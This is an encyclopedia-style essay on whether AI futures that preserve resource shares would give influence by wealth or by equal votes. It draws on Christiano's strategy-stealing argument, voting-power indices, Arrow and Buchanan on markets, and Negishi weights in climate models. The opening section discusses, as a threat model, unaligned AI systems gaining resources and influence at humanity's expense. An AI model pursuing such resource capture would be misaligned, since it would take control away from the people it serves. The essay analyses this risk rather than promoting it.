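# Influence by property or by equal votes in AI futures that preserve resource shares

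## The idea of preserving resource shares

Preserving resource shares is a standard for judging how the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) turns out. A future is acceptable by this standard, at least in terms of who controls it, if those who held some fraction of the world's resources before advanced AI hold about the same fraction afterwards. This is called a share-preserving future. "Resources" covers money, land, factories, computing hardware and anything else that lets its holder affect what happens.

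The idea comes from work on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the goals their users or developers intend. Researchers in that field worry that AI systems with other goals could outcompete people and end up controlling most of the world, so a natural way to measure safety is to compare what people held before with what they hold afterwards. But people hold very unequal amounts, so a future that keeps everyone's share also keeps the inequality. Democracies distribute influence differently, by giving each person one vote.

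### Christiano's argument

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world in which people control 99% of resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. He asked whether people could then expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to end up serving purposes that people like. The AI's share might grow at people's expense, because an AI that only makes paperclips, the field's stock example, can plan for that fixed goal from the start, while people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

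Christiano's argument that it would not grow runs as follows.

1. Divide the people into 99 groups, each controlling 1% of the world's resources. The world now has a hundred players of equal size, 99 of them human and one an AI.
2. Whatever strategy the AI uses to gain influence, each human group uses a matching one, with the help of aligned AI that is just as capable.
3. The hundred players are then alike in size and in method, so none of them can expect to do better than any other.
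4. Each can expect 1% of the influence over the future, and the 99 human groups together can expect 99%.

The reasoning from symmetry comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which analyses games where every player chooses an action and the players then divide a fixed total of 1. The games are symmetric, so a player's payoff depends on what the players do and not on who they are. If the AI's strategy brings it an expected share *e*, each of the 99 groups that copies the strategy also gets an expected *e*, so 100*e* = 1 and *e* is one hundredth. More generally, a coalition *k* times as large as its opponent can secure an expected *k*/(*k* + 1) of the total, provided it knows the opponent's strategy well enough to copy it. People's 99% share is an average over outcomes, and they might get more or less in any single outcome.

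Christiano borrowed the phrase "strategy stealing" from game theory, where it means using a strategy that an opponent could have used. He explained in the comments on his post that the aligned AI uses whatever procedure its rival used to find a good plan, so it does not have to watch the rival.

In this way, people capture what Christiano calls flexible influence, which is control over resources whose holders can decide later how to use them. Savings are a simple example. The flexibility matters because it lets people postpone deciding what the future should contain while they keep pace with a competitor that does not need to make that decision.

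Christiano called the assumption that people can always match an AI's strategy a plausible default and did not claim to have proved it. He supported it with a rough picture of the long run, in which the outcome depends on what is physically possible and on how much influence different preferences have. He thought people can do little about what is physically possible, since that depends mostly on distant stars, and reaching them a few decades sooner would gain little on an astronomical timescale. Short of causing extinction, then, present decisions matter mainly by changing the relative influence of different preferences. Preferences have influence today largely because the people who hold them control resources. Resource gathering is also the easiest kind of strategy to copy, because an aligned AI can earn money exactly as an unaligned one does and pay it into a different account.

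Christiano offered this as an account of how the world works, not of how it should be governed, but it weights preferences largely by the resources behind them. His one example from politics is an exception. In a parliament with obscure rules, a member might find a manoeuvre that favours one set of values and that nobody else can match. He suggested that copying might then work only between whole groups, and only if a group kept the option of setting up a different parliament.

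The argument also starts from a favourable position, in which people already hold 99% of resources and know how to build aligned AI that is as capable as unaligned AI. Christiano considered the lack of such knowledge the most important way the assumption could fail. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and were not fighting among themselves would probably keep at least 99%. He was less sure how the world would get there, because he usually worried about scenarios in which alignment fails. Twenty-three other readers recorded a probability that the assumption is good enough to act on. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%.

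Shah's proviso about infighting matters because the argument treats the 99 groups as one side. Each group is an equal slice of resources, not a person, nation or electorate, so one very rich person could in principle make up several of them.

Even if people keep 99% of the influence, it does not follow that things go well. Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, made this point in a comment on Christiano's post. Christiano had written that he might defend an alignment scheme by arguing that it would lead to an "OK outcome" under a strategy-stealing assumption. Wei Dai replied that "strategy-stealing assumption" now had two meanings. The narrow one is that people can capture as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI of similar size. The stronger one adds that human values and the universe are such that influence captured this way leads to an OK outcome. He thought that people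 in the discussion, including himself, switched between the two meanings, and he suggested giving them separate names.

Wei Dai doubted the stronger version because some highly consequential decisions might have to be made before a long race for resources is over, in which case delaying them would be harmful. People might also misjudge their own long-term interests. Christiano shared some of this concern, and worried that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time". Besides these worries about timing and error, the missing premise has to cover distribution, because whether human control of 99% of resources leads to a good outcome depends partly on which humans control them.

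### Humanity's share and each person's share

Write *H* for the fraction of the world's resources that people hold between them, and *d* for one person's fraction of what people hold. That person's share of the world's resources is then

*s* = *H* × *d*.

If Christiano's argument succeeds, *H* stays near 0.99. The argument has no bearing on *d*, because the same *H* is compatible with any division among people.

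According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* (2026), the richest tenth of the world's people own three-quarters of its wealth, the poorest half own 2%, and everyone in between owns about 23%. The table uses wealth as a stand-in for resources and shows three ways of dividing humanity's 99%.

| How people divide their 99% | People now in the richest tenth | People in between | People now in the poorest half |
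|---|---|---|---|
| In today's proportions | about 74% | about 23% | about 2% |
| Equally | 9.9% | 39.6% | 49.5% |
| One rich person owns everything | 99% | 0% | 0% |

Unaligned AI holds 1% in every row. Someone who asks only whether humanity has kept its share will find no difference between them.

Taylor proved a guarantee for large coalitions, but she also proved that in some symmetric games a majority can take almost everything. In her example, every player names a number, and those who name the most popular number split the total. A majority can privately agree on a random number, which everyone else then has to guess. Taylor was thinking of AI systems, but suppose that each player is an equal unit of wealth. The richest tenth of people then control three-quarters of the players, which makes them the majority and leaves the other nine-tenths of humanity in the minority, without a guarantee.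 Real economies need not resemble this game, but the same result that protects humanity against a small AI would, within humanity, protect the people who own the most.

The claim that each person keeps their own share comes separately from economic arguments about what happens when AI can do all the work. The essayist L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argued that those who own significant capital when AI replaces human labour would have a permanent advantage. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do.) The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, summarised the reasoning before giving his doubts about it. Once AI does all labour, including founding companies, nobody can increase their share of wealth by working. Everyone has access to about equally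 good AI investment advice, so everyone earns the same rate of return. If every fortune grows by the same factor *g*, a person who began with wealth *w* out of a human total *W* ends with *gw* out of *gW*, which is the same fraction as before, so *d* stays the same even if the economy grows enormously.

A share-preserving future combines two independent results. AI systems could take most of the world's resources while people kept the same proportions of what remained, or humanity could keep its 99% but redistribute it among people.

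Simon Lermen (2026), in *On owning galaxies*, saw no reason why an AI aligned with humanity's interests would keep whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. Alexander replied in the comments that this kind of alignment is possible but that mainstream research is not working on it. He thought an aligned AI would more likely follow a specification written by the company that made it, as a good employee follows instructions, and that the later economy would then grow out of the existing one. The disagreement is about what developers will align AI to. Present property rights have a fair chance of surviving if developers align AI to instructions that include obeying existing law, but they have much less protection if developers align it to the general good.

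Governments could also change the shares, and Alexander thought it quite likely that democratic governments would tax great fortunes once economic growth no longer depended on them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel forecast that inequality would widen without such taxes, because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns.

Even the milder case, in which every share stays the same, preserves a very unequal starting point. According to the World Inequality Lab, the richest 0.001% of people, fewer than 60,000, own over 6% of the world's wealth, three times as much as the poorest half of humanity. Trammell and Patel note that about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. Someone who starts with no share would still have none, however fast the economy grows.

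People with tiny shares need not be poor. L Rudolf L calculated that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled sixteen times, 1% of it would be enough to give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. In a world that rich, people with tiny shares could live very well on gifts or a state income. They would still lack a way to affect the world's future, so their complaint would be about influence more than comfort.

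### Influence by property and influence by person

Under equal influence, each person has the same say, regardless of what they own. One vote per adult is the familiar approximation. Under property-weighted influence, a person's say is proportional to what they own, as at a shareholders' meeting where each share carries one vote. If the world's people made decisions this way today, the richest tenth would outvote everyone else by three to one.

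In a plutocracy, the wealthy decide joint questions because they are wealthy. Joint questions, such as whether to go to war or what the criminal law should be, have one answer that binds everybody. A rich person who spends a fortune on a private moon decides nothing for anyone else, and a country with very unequal fortunes is not a plutocracy if it still settles such questions by equal votes. L Rudolf L expected holders of capital to gain power over physical and intellectual achievements, but not necessarily over people, so long as liberal institutions stayed strong. He considered the equal representation of every person the best thing in people's favour, but noted that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

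A future that preserves humanity's share of resources might still end self-government, the arrangement in which people jointly make the rules they live under. If a single owner held humanity's 99%, it is hard to see what self-government would consist of. The share-preserving future is a harder case, because nobody has lost the share they started with and elections may continue as before. Whether the voters still govern depends on how much control the richest tenth, with three-quarters of the resources, have over the questions that everyone has to settle together.

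## How a share of resources differs from a share of power

Owning three-quarters of the world's wealth need not give the richest tenth three-quarters of the influence. How much they get depends on the kind of decision and on what "influence" means, since people use the word in at least three senses.

Formal influence is a person's share of the votes. One of a million equal voters has a formal influence of one millionth, and someone who owns a tenth of a company's voting shares has a formal influence of one tenth.

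Voting power is a person's chance of changing an outcome. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defined it as the difference between two probabilities:

power = Pr(motion passes, if this person votes yes) − Pr(motion passes, if this person votes no).

If a motion has a 60% chance of passing when someone votes for it and a 40% chance when they vote against it, that person's power is 0.2. A dictator has power 1, and someone whose vote never matters has power 0.

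Control over resources is the fraction of resources whose use a person decides, and it requires no vote. Christiano's argument about humanity's 99% concerns this third sense, while most arguments about democracy concern the other two.

### Divisible and joint decisions

A decision is divisible if each person can decide for their own part, and joint if one outcome binds everyone. If a hundred people each own a plot of land in a valley, what to plant is a divisible decision, because each can choose for their own plot. Whether to dam the river is a joint decision, because the valley either floods or stays dry.

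In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) similarly distinguished what people accomplish "jointly" through government from what they accomplish "severally". He compared the market to proportional representation (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2012). Each man can "vote" for the colour of tie he wants and get it, whatever the majority prefers, whereas political decisions usually require people to conform. Friedman concluded that markets are valuable partly because they reduce the number of questions people have to settle politically.

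His comparison works for ties, except that buyers in a market get goods in proportion to the money they spend, while parties in a proportional system win seats in proportion to the number of people who vote for them. Someone with ten times the money can buy ten times as many ties, so a market gives more weight to the wants of people who own more.

Joint decisions raise a different problem. When a country decides whether to go to war, not everyone can fully control the answer, and a person who shares control with others has less of it. In *Freedom and Voting Power*, the economist Itai Sher (2018) therefore treats control as a scarce resource and asks which voting rules allocate it efficiently and fairly.

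Some decisions, like the one about the dam, are joint for physical reasons, and others are joint because of a society's rules. Worship is a joint decision in a state that imposes one religion and a divisible one in a state that allows freedom of worship. Many decisions fall in between. For example, a farmer who chooses what to spray on his own plot also affects the water downstream. As a society makes more decisions divisible, how it counts votes matters less and how property is distributed matters more.

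### A hundred owners

Suppose that the hundred people in the valley own 100 units of resources between them. One person owns 40 units, nine own 5 each, and the other ninety share the remaining 15 equally, with a sixth of a unit each. The author calculated all the figures for this hypothetical example. The top tenth owns a larger share than in the real world (85% compared with 75%), but so does the poorest half (about 8% compared with 2%).

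In a divisible decision, the ninety small owners direct 15% of the resources. If everyone owned the same amount, they would direct 90%.

When votes in a joint decision are counted by holdings, a motion needs more than 50 votes. The large owner and three of the middle owners have 40 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 55, so 4 people can outvote the other 96. The large owner cannot pass a motion alone, but passing one against him takes at least 40 people: all 9 middle owners and 31 of the small ones. With equal votes, passing any motion takes 51 people.

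The small owners are weak in both kinds of decision, but in a divisible one they can still use their 15 units as they like, whatever the others do with the remaining 85. If they lose a joint decision, they get none of what they wanted.

Now suppose the large owner buys 11 more units and holds 51. In a divisible decision, he directs 51% of the resources and the other ninety-nine people direct 49%. In a joint decision counted by holdings, he decides everything alone. The others still have 49% of the votes but no voting power, because no combination of them can change a result.

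A small holder can also have votes but no power when nobody has a majority. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, give the example of four voters with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the three larger voters make a majority, so the voter with 6 is as powerful as the voter with 12, and the voter with 2 can never affect the result. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, notes that Luxembourg likewise had a vote but no influence on outcomes in the Council of the European Union from 1958 to 1972.

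### An index of voting power

The usual way to measure this gap is the Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and John Banzhaf rediscovered in the 1960s. To find one voter's index:

1. List every way in which the other voters could vote yes or no. With *n* voters in all, there are 2^(*n*−1) combinations.
2. Count the combinations in which this voter decides the result, because the motion passes with his or her votes and fails without them.
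3. Divide that count by 2^(*n*−1).

For each voter in the four-voter example, the other three can vote in eight ways. The voter with 12 votes decides the result in four of them, so that voter's index is 1/2. The index is also 1/2 for the voters with 9 and 6 votes, and 0 for the voter with 2. Counting every combination equally assumes that the other voters each toss a fair coin, so the index is Gelman's definition of power under that assumption.

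The results for the valley are as follows.

| | Share of votes, by holdings | Chance of deciding, by holdings | Chance of deciding, equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large owner | 40% | 99.6% | 8% |
| Each middle owner | 5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Each small owner | 0.17% | 0.001% | 8% |

With 40% of the votes, the large owner almost always decides the outcome. He loses only if people with about 50 of the other 60 units vote against him, which rarely happens when they vote by coin toss. Researchers often rescale the index so that everyone's power adds up to 100%. On that scale, the large owner has about 96% of the power, the nine middle owners together have 3.4%, and the ninety small owners together have 0.1%.

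Weighting votes by holdings also reduces the total amount of control. With equal votes, each of the hundred people has an 8% chance of deciding the result. With votes by holdings, the average chance is about 1%, the same as if the group chose one person by lottery to decide. Sher compares majority voting with such a lottery and calls the lottery inefficient because it gives everyone equal control, but less than majority voting does.

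The size of the large owner's advantage depends on the choice of index. The Shapley–Shubik index, the main alternative to the Banzhaf index, measures how often each voter gives a coalition its majority when voters join one at a time in random order. On this index, the large owner has about 62% of the power. The two indices can differ even more. Petróczy calculated that a voter with 20% of the votes, facing 300 small voters who share the rest equally, has 99.9% of the power on the Banzhaf index and 25% on the Shapley–Shubik index. She used the Banzhaf index in her study because earlier research had found that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the influence of the largest members of real voting bodies.

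The majority a motion needs also affects how much power each owner has. If the valley required more than 60 votes, the large owner could veto any motion, because the others have only 60 between them. Petróczy studied the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend largely on a country's economic weight, and found that power would match votes most closely if decisions needed a majority of 58% or 59%. She points out that members may find it easier to change this threshold than to renegotiate their votes.

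### Do people vote like coins?

The main objection to the Banzhaf index is that it assumes people vote as if by tossing coins. Gelman and colleagues tested this assumption on American and European elections. If voters tossed coins, quadrupling the electorate would halve each voter's chance of casting the deciding vote. In the data, the chance fell to about a quarter of its original value. Coin tosses nearly cancel out in a large electorate, which makes the results very close. Real elections in large places are less close because events and shared interests move many voters in the same direction.

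If the valley's ninety small owners each vote by tossing a coin, about 45 vote each way, and their 15 units usually produce a margin of less than 2. If they all vote together, the margin is 15. As a bloc they would decide the result about 5% of the time, even if everyone else kept tossing coins, whereas one small owner voting independently decides it about once in 94,000 votes.

The large owner's 99.6% is therefore an unreliable guide to votes that set rich against poor. The other ninety-nine owners might all vote to tax only the largest fortune, and they would win by 60 to 40. If the proposal were to tax the ten largest fortunes, those ten owners might all vote against it and win by 85 to 15. The index averages over every possible pattern of voting, and these two patterns would be so rare if owners voted by coin toss that they barely affect the average.

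Defenders of the index can reply that it instead measures what political theorists call *a priori* voting power. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, describe this as the power a person has because of the voting rules alone, whatever anyone's preferences are. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* offers some experimental support for using the index this way. It reports that when people bargained over votes in supervised online chat rooms, two standard indices reflected the power of blocks of votes, while simple shares of the votes did not. But the researchers designed the chat rooms to remove the outside political forces that make real voters vote together. The index is useful for comparing voting rules but much less useful for predicting who will win a particular vote.

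A different criticism, from Abizadeh and Vetta, is that the index counts only deciding votes. If a proposal passes 3–0, none of the three voters decided the result, since it would have passed 2–1 anyway. They argue that each voter still helped cause the result, and propose a measure that gives partial credit. This matters for equal voting because most people will never cast a deciding vote in a national election but may reasonably think they took part in the decision.

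### What "more plutocratic" means

Equal votes and votes by holdings are two cases of a more general rule, in which a person with wealth *w* has a voting weight of *w* to the power *a*. That person's share of all the votes is then

*wᵃ* ÷ (the sum of everyone's *wᵃ*).

If *a* = 0, everyone's weight is 1, so votes are equal. If *a* = 1, each unit of wealth carries one vote. Between 0 and 1, richer people have more votes, but votes grow more slowly than wealth. Above 1, votes grow faster than wealth. The economist Roland Bénabou used this formula in *Unequal Societies* (2000) to model how countries choose their level of redistribution, and called the case *a* = 1 "one dollar, one vote".

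For the same distribution of wealth, one way of making joint decisions is more plutocratic than another if its *a* is higher. The valley's votes change with *a* as follows.

| Value of *a* | The large owner | Nine middle owners | Ninety small owners | Fewest people who can outvote the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal votes) | 1% | 9% | 90% | 51 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 32% | 58% | 23 |
| 1 (one unit, one vote) | 40% | 45% | 15% | 4 |
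| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.1% | 1 |

The large owner is 240 times as rich as a small owner. He has about 15 times as many votes if *a* is 0.5, and 240 times as many if *a* is 1. The small owners together hold a majority until *a* reaches about 0.58, so a society could give the wealthy considerably more votes without letting them outvote everyone else. But that majority is only useful if the small owners agree. If *a* is 0.5, the ten richest people need only thirteen small owners as allies.

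People who own nothing have a weight of 0 for any *a* above 0, so even a slightly plutocratic rule of this form excludes them completely. A real system could avoid this by giving everyone a basic vote and the wealthy extra votes.

The formula applies to actual influence as well as formal votes. *Political Inequality* (2023) describes democracies that seem to be moving from "one person, one vote" towards "one euro, one vote". In such a country, *a* is 0 by law, but its effective value is above 0 because money affects politics in other ways.

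More inequality can give the wealthy more say even if *a* stays the same. Bénabou showed this for questions on which people's preferences are ordered by wealth, such as how much to redistribute. The result then depends on the preferences of a pivotal voter, who has half the votes on either side. Bénabou assumed that the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve with standard deviation Δ, and found that the pivotal voter is richer than a fraction Φ(*a*Δ) of people, where Φ gives the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If *a* and Δ are both 1, the pivotal voter is richer than 84% of people. If Δ rises to 2 and *a* stays at 1, the pivotal voter is richer than about 98%. With equal votes (*a* = 0), the pivotal voter is the person in the middle of the wealth distribution, however unequal wealth becomes.

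Bénabou preferred to make a person's political weight depend on their rank in the wealth distribution, partly because people compete for political influence and the wealth needed to gain it tends to rise as a society gets richer. When weight depends on rank, greater inequality does not change who the pivotal voter is.

Economic growth by itself has no effect under either version. If every fortune grows by the same factor, as in a share-preserving future, everyone keeps the same rank. Everyone also keeps the same share of the votes, because growth multiplies every *wᵃ* equally. The vote shares would change only if growth, or the AI behind it, changed *a* by making money more or less useful in politics.

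## Markets as a way of combining preferences

In a capitalist democracy, people make most political decisions by voting and most economic ones by buying and selling. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), treated both as methods of social choice, or ways of turning many people's preferences into one outcome for society. His book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) opens with a sentence that makes the same pairing, which Gaertner quotes in *Discussion of Arrow’s Paper* (1997). Arrow contrasted voting and the market with dictatorship and rule by religious or traditional codes, which avoid conflicts between people's wills by relying on a single will.

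In a valley divided among a hundred owners, nobody has to decide how much land should grow barley. If people want more barley, they bid up its price, and growers plant more. The harvest depends on what everyone wants and how much each person can spend.

### Buying compared with voting

James Buchanan, later a Nobel laureate in economics, responded to Arrow in two papers. In "Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets", he denied that people in a market make a collective decision. "Individual Choice in Voting and the Market" (1954), translated into French as *Vote et marché*, compared buying with voting and found six differences.

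| | Buying | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Buyers know they will get what they choose | Voters cannot know which option will win |
| Participation | Buyers take prices as given and choose for themselves | Voters know they are helping to choose for a group |
| Responsibility | Each buyer bears the cost of the choice | Voters share responsibility and can abstain |
| Alternatives | More of one good means somewhat less of another | Choosing one option usually rules out the rest |
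| Coercion | Nobody can outvote a buyer | The losing side has to accept a result it opposed |
| Power | People usually have unequal amounts to spend | People ideally have equal votes |

Only the difference in power has to do with wealth. The other differences between markets and elections would remain if everyone had the same amount to spend. Buchanan therefore thought the phrase "one dollar, one vote" misleading, because it suggests that a market is an election in which some people have extra votes.

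Buchanan also expected the same person to express different preferences when voting and when buying or selling in a market. A man might vote for prohibition while still visiting his bootlegger, and see no inconsistency. A business owner who puts up billboards might vote to ban them, because he would rather nobody had them than everybody did. Buchanan thought voting could bring out people's concern for the general interest, but he suspected that some apparently public-spirited votes come from people who have not properly considered the costs.

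Arrow made a related distinction between tastes, which concern a person's own consumption, and values, which include views about how society should be. He wrote that the market takes only tastes into account. Someone may enjoy a neighbour's well-kept lawn almost as much as their own, but that enjoyment does not directly affect what the neighbour does. Similarly, if people owned separate parts of space, each could use their part as they liked, and anyone who objected could do little except pay them to stop.

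People who distrust majorities favor markets mainly because they involve less coercion. Bruno Leoni, an Italian legal scholar, devoted the last chapter of *Freedom and the Law* to this difference, and FEE's *The Crazy Arithmetic of Voting* (2008) recommends the chapter. Leoni compared majority voting to a battle, in which the larger side takes everything. If 51 of the valley's owners vote for barley and 49 for wheat, the valley grows only barley, whereas in a market it would grow both.

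Buchanan accepted that people in a market usually have unequal purchasing power, but he called this an inequality of power, not of freedom. Following the economist Frank Knight, he defined freedom narrowly as the absence of coercion. By this definition, a person who owns nothing is free in a market because nobody overrules their choices, but they have no power because they cannot afford any of the options.

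Buchanan did not think that this settled the matter in favour of markets. He wrote that markets often become unacceptable because of how they distribute power, and that people who want equal power have a reason to prefer voting. But he thought a society should decide who has how much purchasing power separately from whether to use a market or a ballot. If it can redistribute purchasing power first, voting loses this advantage. He acknowledged that many real societies cannot settle the two questions separately.

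Buchanan also held that people must decide by ballot whether to redistribute and how much. In a future that preserves resource shares and leaves everything else to markets, that question is already settled without a vote.

### Efficiency and the starting distribution

Economists usually defend markets as efficient. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. In a competitive equilibrium, people buy and sell at prices where supply equals demand, and everyone gets the best they can afford at those prices. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics states that, under certain conditions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

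The theorem requires that people take prices as given, that there is a market for everything they care about, and that everyone could always benefit from slightly more of something. The standard version also covers only private goods and people who care only about their own consumption. Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, notes that in models with an infinite future and infinitely many people, competitive markets may be inefficient even if there is one for every good.

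The condition about prices is doubtful when wealth is very unequal. Hammond points out that in an economy with finitely many people, nearly everyone has some influence on prices. A small owner's influence is negligible, but someone with 40% of the valley's resources could raise the price of food by leaving fields unplanted.

Even where the theorem applies, it gives no reason to prefer one distribution of wealth to another. An outcome in which one person owns everything is Pareto efficient if giving any of it to someone else would make the owner worse off. An equal distribution, or one that keeps today's proportions, can also be efficient.

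Conversely, the second fundamental theorem states that a competitive market can reach almost any Pareto efficient outcome if the government first makes suitable lump-sum transfers. These are taxes and payments that do not depend on anything a person does, so nobody can avoid them by changing their behaviour. The theorem also requires preferences and production to be convex, which roughly means that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that producers gain nothing from operating on a larger scale. Hammond describes the main exceptions as "oligarchic" outcomes, in which some people are so well off that they would not benefit even from being given everyone else's goods.

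The second theorem weakens the efficiency argument for preserving existing shares, because in theory a society could redistribute first and still have an efficient market. In practice, it would need a way to redistribute. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, quotes the remark that unrestricted lump-sum transfers "scarcely exist outside the confines of economic theory". He also quotes the objection that the theorem has little practical relevance if there is no political mechanism to redistribute ownership, or if those in charge are reluctant to use it.

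### The weights implicit in a market outcome

A market outcome is also the division of resources that an imaginary planner would choose to maximize a weighted sum of people's well-being, if the planner used particular weights. In 1960, the economist Takashi Negishi showed that each person's weight must be one divided by their marginal utility of wealth, which is the improvement in their well-being from one more unit of wealth.

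In the valley, with a single kind of resource, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Let *u*(*x*) be the well-being that anyone gets from *x* units of resources, with diminishing returns, and let *αᵢ* be person *i*'s weight. The planner divides the 100 units to make the sum of everyone's *αᵢu*(*xᵢ*) as large as possible.
2. At the best division, moving a little from one person to another cannot raise the total. This means that *αᵢu′*(*xᵢ*) is the same for everyone, where *u′* is marginal utility.
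3. The market leaves each person with their own wealth, *wᵢ*. If the planner is to choose this division, *αᵢu′*(*wᵢ*) must be the same for everyone.
4. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so the common value can be 1. Then *αᵢ* = 1/*u′*(*wᵢ*).

The argument extends to many goods. In a competitive market, each person spends until their last dollar adds the same amount to their well-being whichever good they spend it on. That amount is their marginal utility of wealth, so one more unit of a good adds its price times that amount to their well-being. Multiplying by the Negishi weight cancels the marginal utility of wealth and leaves only the price, which is the same for everyone, so the planner has no reason to move any good from one person to another.

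Economists can also use Negishi's result to calculate a market outcome. They guess a set of weights, work out how far each person's consumption is from what that person can afford, adjust the weights to reduce the gap, and repeat (Stanton 2010, *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*). What people own therefore determines the final weights.

The faster the returns to wealth diminish, the more unequal the weights are. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics, a person with wealth *w* has a marginal utility of 1/*w* and a weight of *w*, so people's weights are proportional to their shares of wealth. The valley's large owner is 240 times as rich as a small owner, so his well-being counts 240 times as much.

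More generally, suppose that marginal utility is 1 divided by *w* to the power *η*, where a higher *η* means that returns diminish faster and *η* = 1 gives logarithmic utility. The weight is then *w* to the power *η*, which has the same form as the rule for votes that grow with wealth. If *η* is 2, the large owner's well-being counts 240², or 57,600, times as much as a small owner's.

The faster returns diminish, the more good a unit of wealth does for a poor person compared with a rich one. This normally strengthens the case for redistribution, and it means that a planner needs more extreme weights to justify leaving the unit with the rich person. A planner who weighted everyone in the valley equally would keep moving resources from the large owner to the others until each person had one unit.

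Nobody in a real market applies these weights, and the figure of 240 depends on comparing different people's well-being. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that such comparisons have no scientific basis, and Stanton describes how most economic theorists came to agree with him. If the large owner got 240 times as much well-being as a small owner would from the same wealth, then under logarithmic utility the two would have equal weights. But someone who rejects all comparisons of well-being also cannot say that a market maximises society's well-being, only that its outcome is efficient.

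### The dispute over weights in climate models

Several leading climate models use Negishi weights explicitly. These models represent the economy and the climate together to calculate how far each region of the world should cut its emissions, and some of them do this by maximising the sum of the regions' well-being. With equal weights and diminishing returns to income, they would also recommend moving income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal. Modellers prevent this by using Negishi weights, which are higher for richer regions. Alan Manne, who helped build the MERGE model, wrote that the weights could be seen as "each region's dollar voting rights in the allocation of the world's resources".

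Modellers have defended the weights mainly on practical grounds. They consider huge transfers between regions politically unrealistic and want to use the models to study climate policy. Keller and colleagues, whom Stanton quotes, acknowledged that such transfers would greatly improve social welfare, but feared that without the weights climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". William Nordhaus, who developed the RICE model, gave a different defence, which Lang quotes. He wrote that if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no moral force. On this view, the weights help simulate a market but do not show what anyone should do.

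Stanton objected that people do use the results as a guide. The models produce an "optimal" policy, and most readers do not know that it assumes global redistribution is out of the question. She also found the weights inconsistent. With them, a dollar counts for more in a poorer generation than in a richer one, but at any given time it counts the same in a poor region as in a rich one. She suggested, among other remedies, that modellers publish results with and without the weights.

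Lang's study answers the practical defence more directly, because it gives everyone equal weight even with transfers ruled out. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on Stanton's article, likewise argues that even if redistribution is impossible, a good policy counts its effects on each person's well-being equally. Using the RICE model, Lang found that equal weights raise the best worldwide carbon price for 2025 by about 15%. If carbon prices can be higher in rich regions than in poor ones, total emissions fall by 21% compared with the Negishi-weighted policy.

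The worldwide price is higher mainly because of Africa, the poorest region in the model and the one that suffers most from climate change. Africa would prefer a carbon price more than twice as high as the United States would, but Negishi weights give it little influence on the result. Lang proved that equal weights raise the worldwide price only if poorer nations want a higher price than richer ones do.

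Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026), in *Coase Meets Negishi*, add that the weights depend on who initially owns what. If countries have a right to pollute, the victims of climate change must pay them to stop, and if countries have a right to a clean atmosphere, the polluters must pay. Both arrangements lead to efficient outcomes, but the weights differ and the costs are divided differently. A share-preserving future would raise a similar problem about distant stars and anything else that nobody owns yet. Preserving existing property would not determine who gets these things, unless people also agreed to divide them in proportion to that property.

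### What Arrow's theorem says about markets

Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society can satisfy a few reasonable conditions for every set of preferences people might have. He applied the result to markets as well as votes and wrote that "the market mechanism does not create a rational social choice". By "rational" he meant only that society's choices fit a single consistent ranking, as one person's choices might.

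Given what people own and what they like, market trade leads to a particular outcome, but it does not rank that outcome against those that different holdings would have produced. Hammond therefore treats the market as a rule for choosing an outcome, which need not follow from any ranking. The theorem shows that people cannot rely on market behaviour to determine which of all possible societies is best. It does not show that markets malfunction or that prices are incoherent.

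Economists have tried to use markets to rank situations by asking whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers and still be better off. Nicholas Kaldor proposed this test, but Tibor Scitovsky found that it can rank each of two situations above the other. This can happen because people's valuations of goods depend on how much money they have. Arrow concluded that "there is no meaning to total output independent of distribution" in an economy with more than one good. A forecast that AI will make the economy a thousand times larger depends on the prices used to value goods, and those prices depend partly on who can afford to buy them.

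Buchanan thought Arrow was asking the wrong question. He wrote, in a sentence Cafe Hayek reprints, that voting and the market both rest on a "philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility". He held that only individuals can be rational, and that a market does not require them to decide anything collectively. Boettke and Leeson, in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, build on this to argue that Arrow's theorem counts against democratic planning of the economy and not against markets.

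Denis (2017) disagrees in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*. Arrow's proof does not refer to voting or markets, so it applies to any method that meets its assumptions. People who trade for their own purposes still jointly produce an allocation of resources, and one can ask whether such allocations fit a consistent ranking. Arrow wrote in the 1963 edition of his book that they could not, because the market satisfies his condition that society's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.

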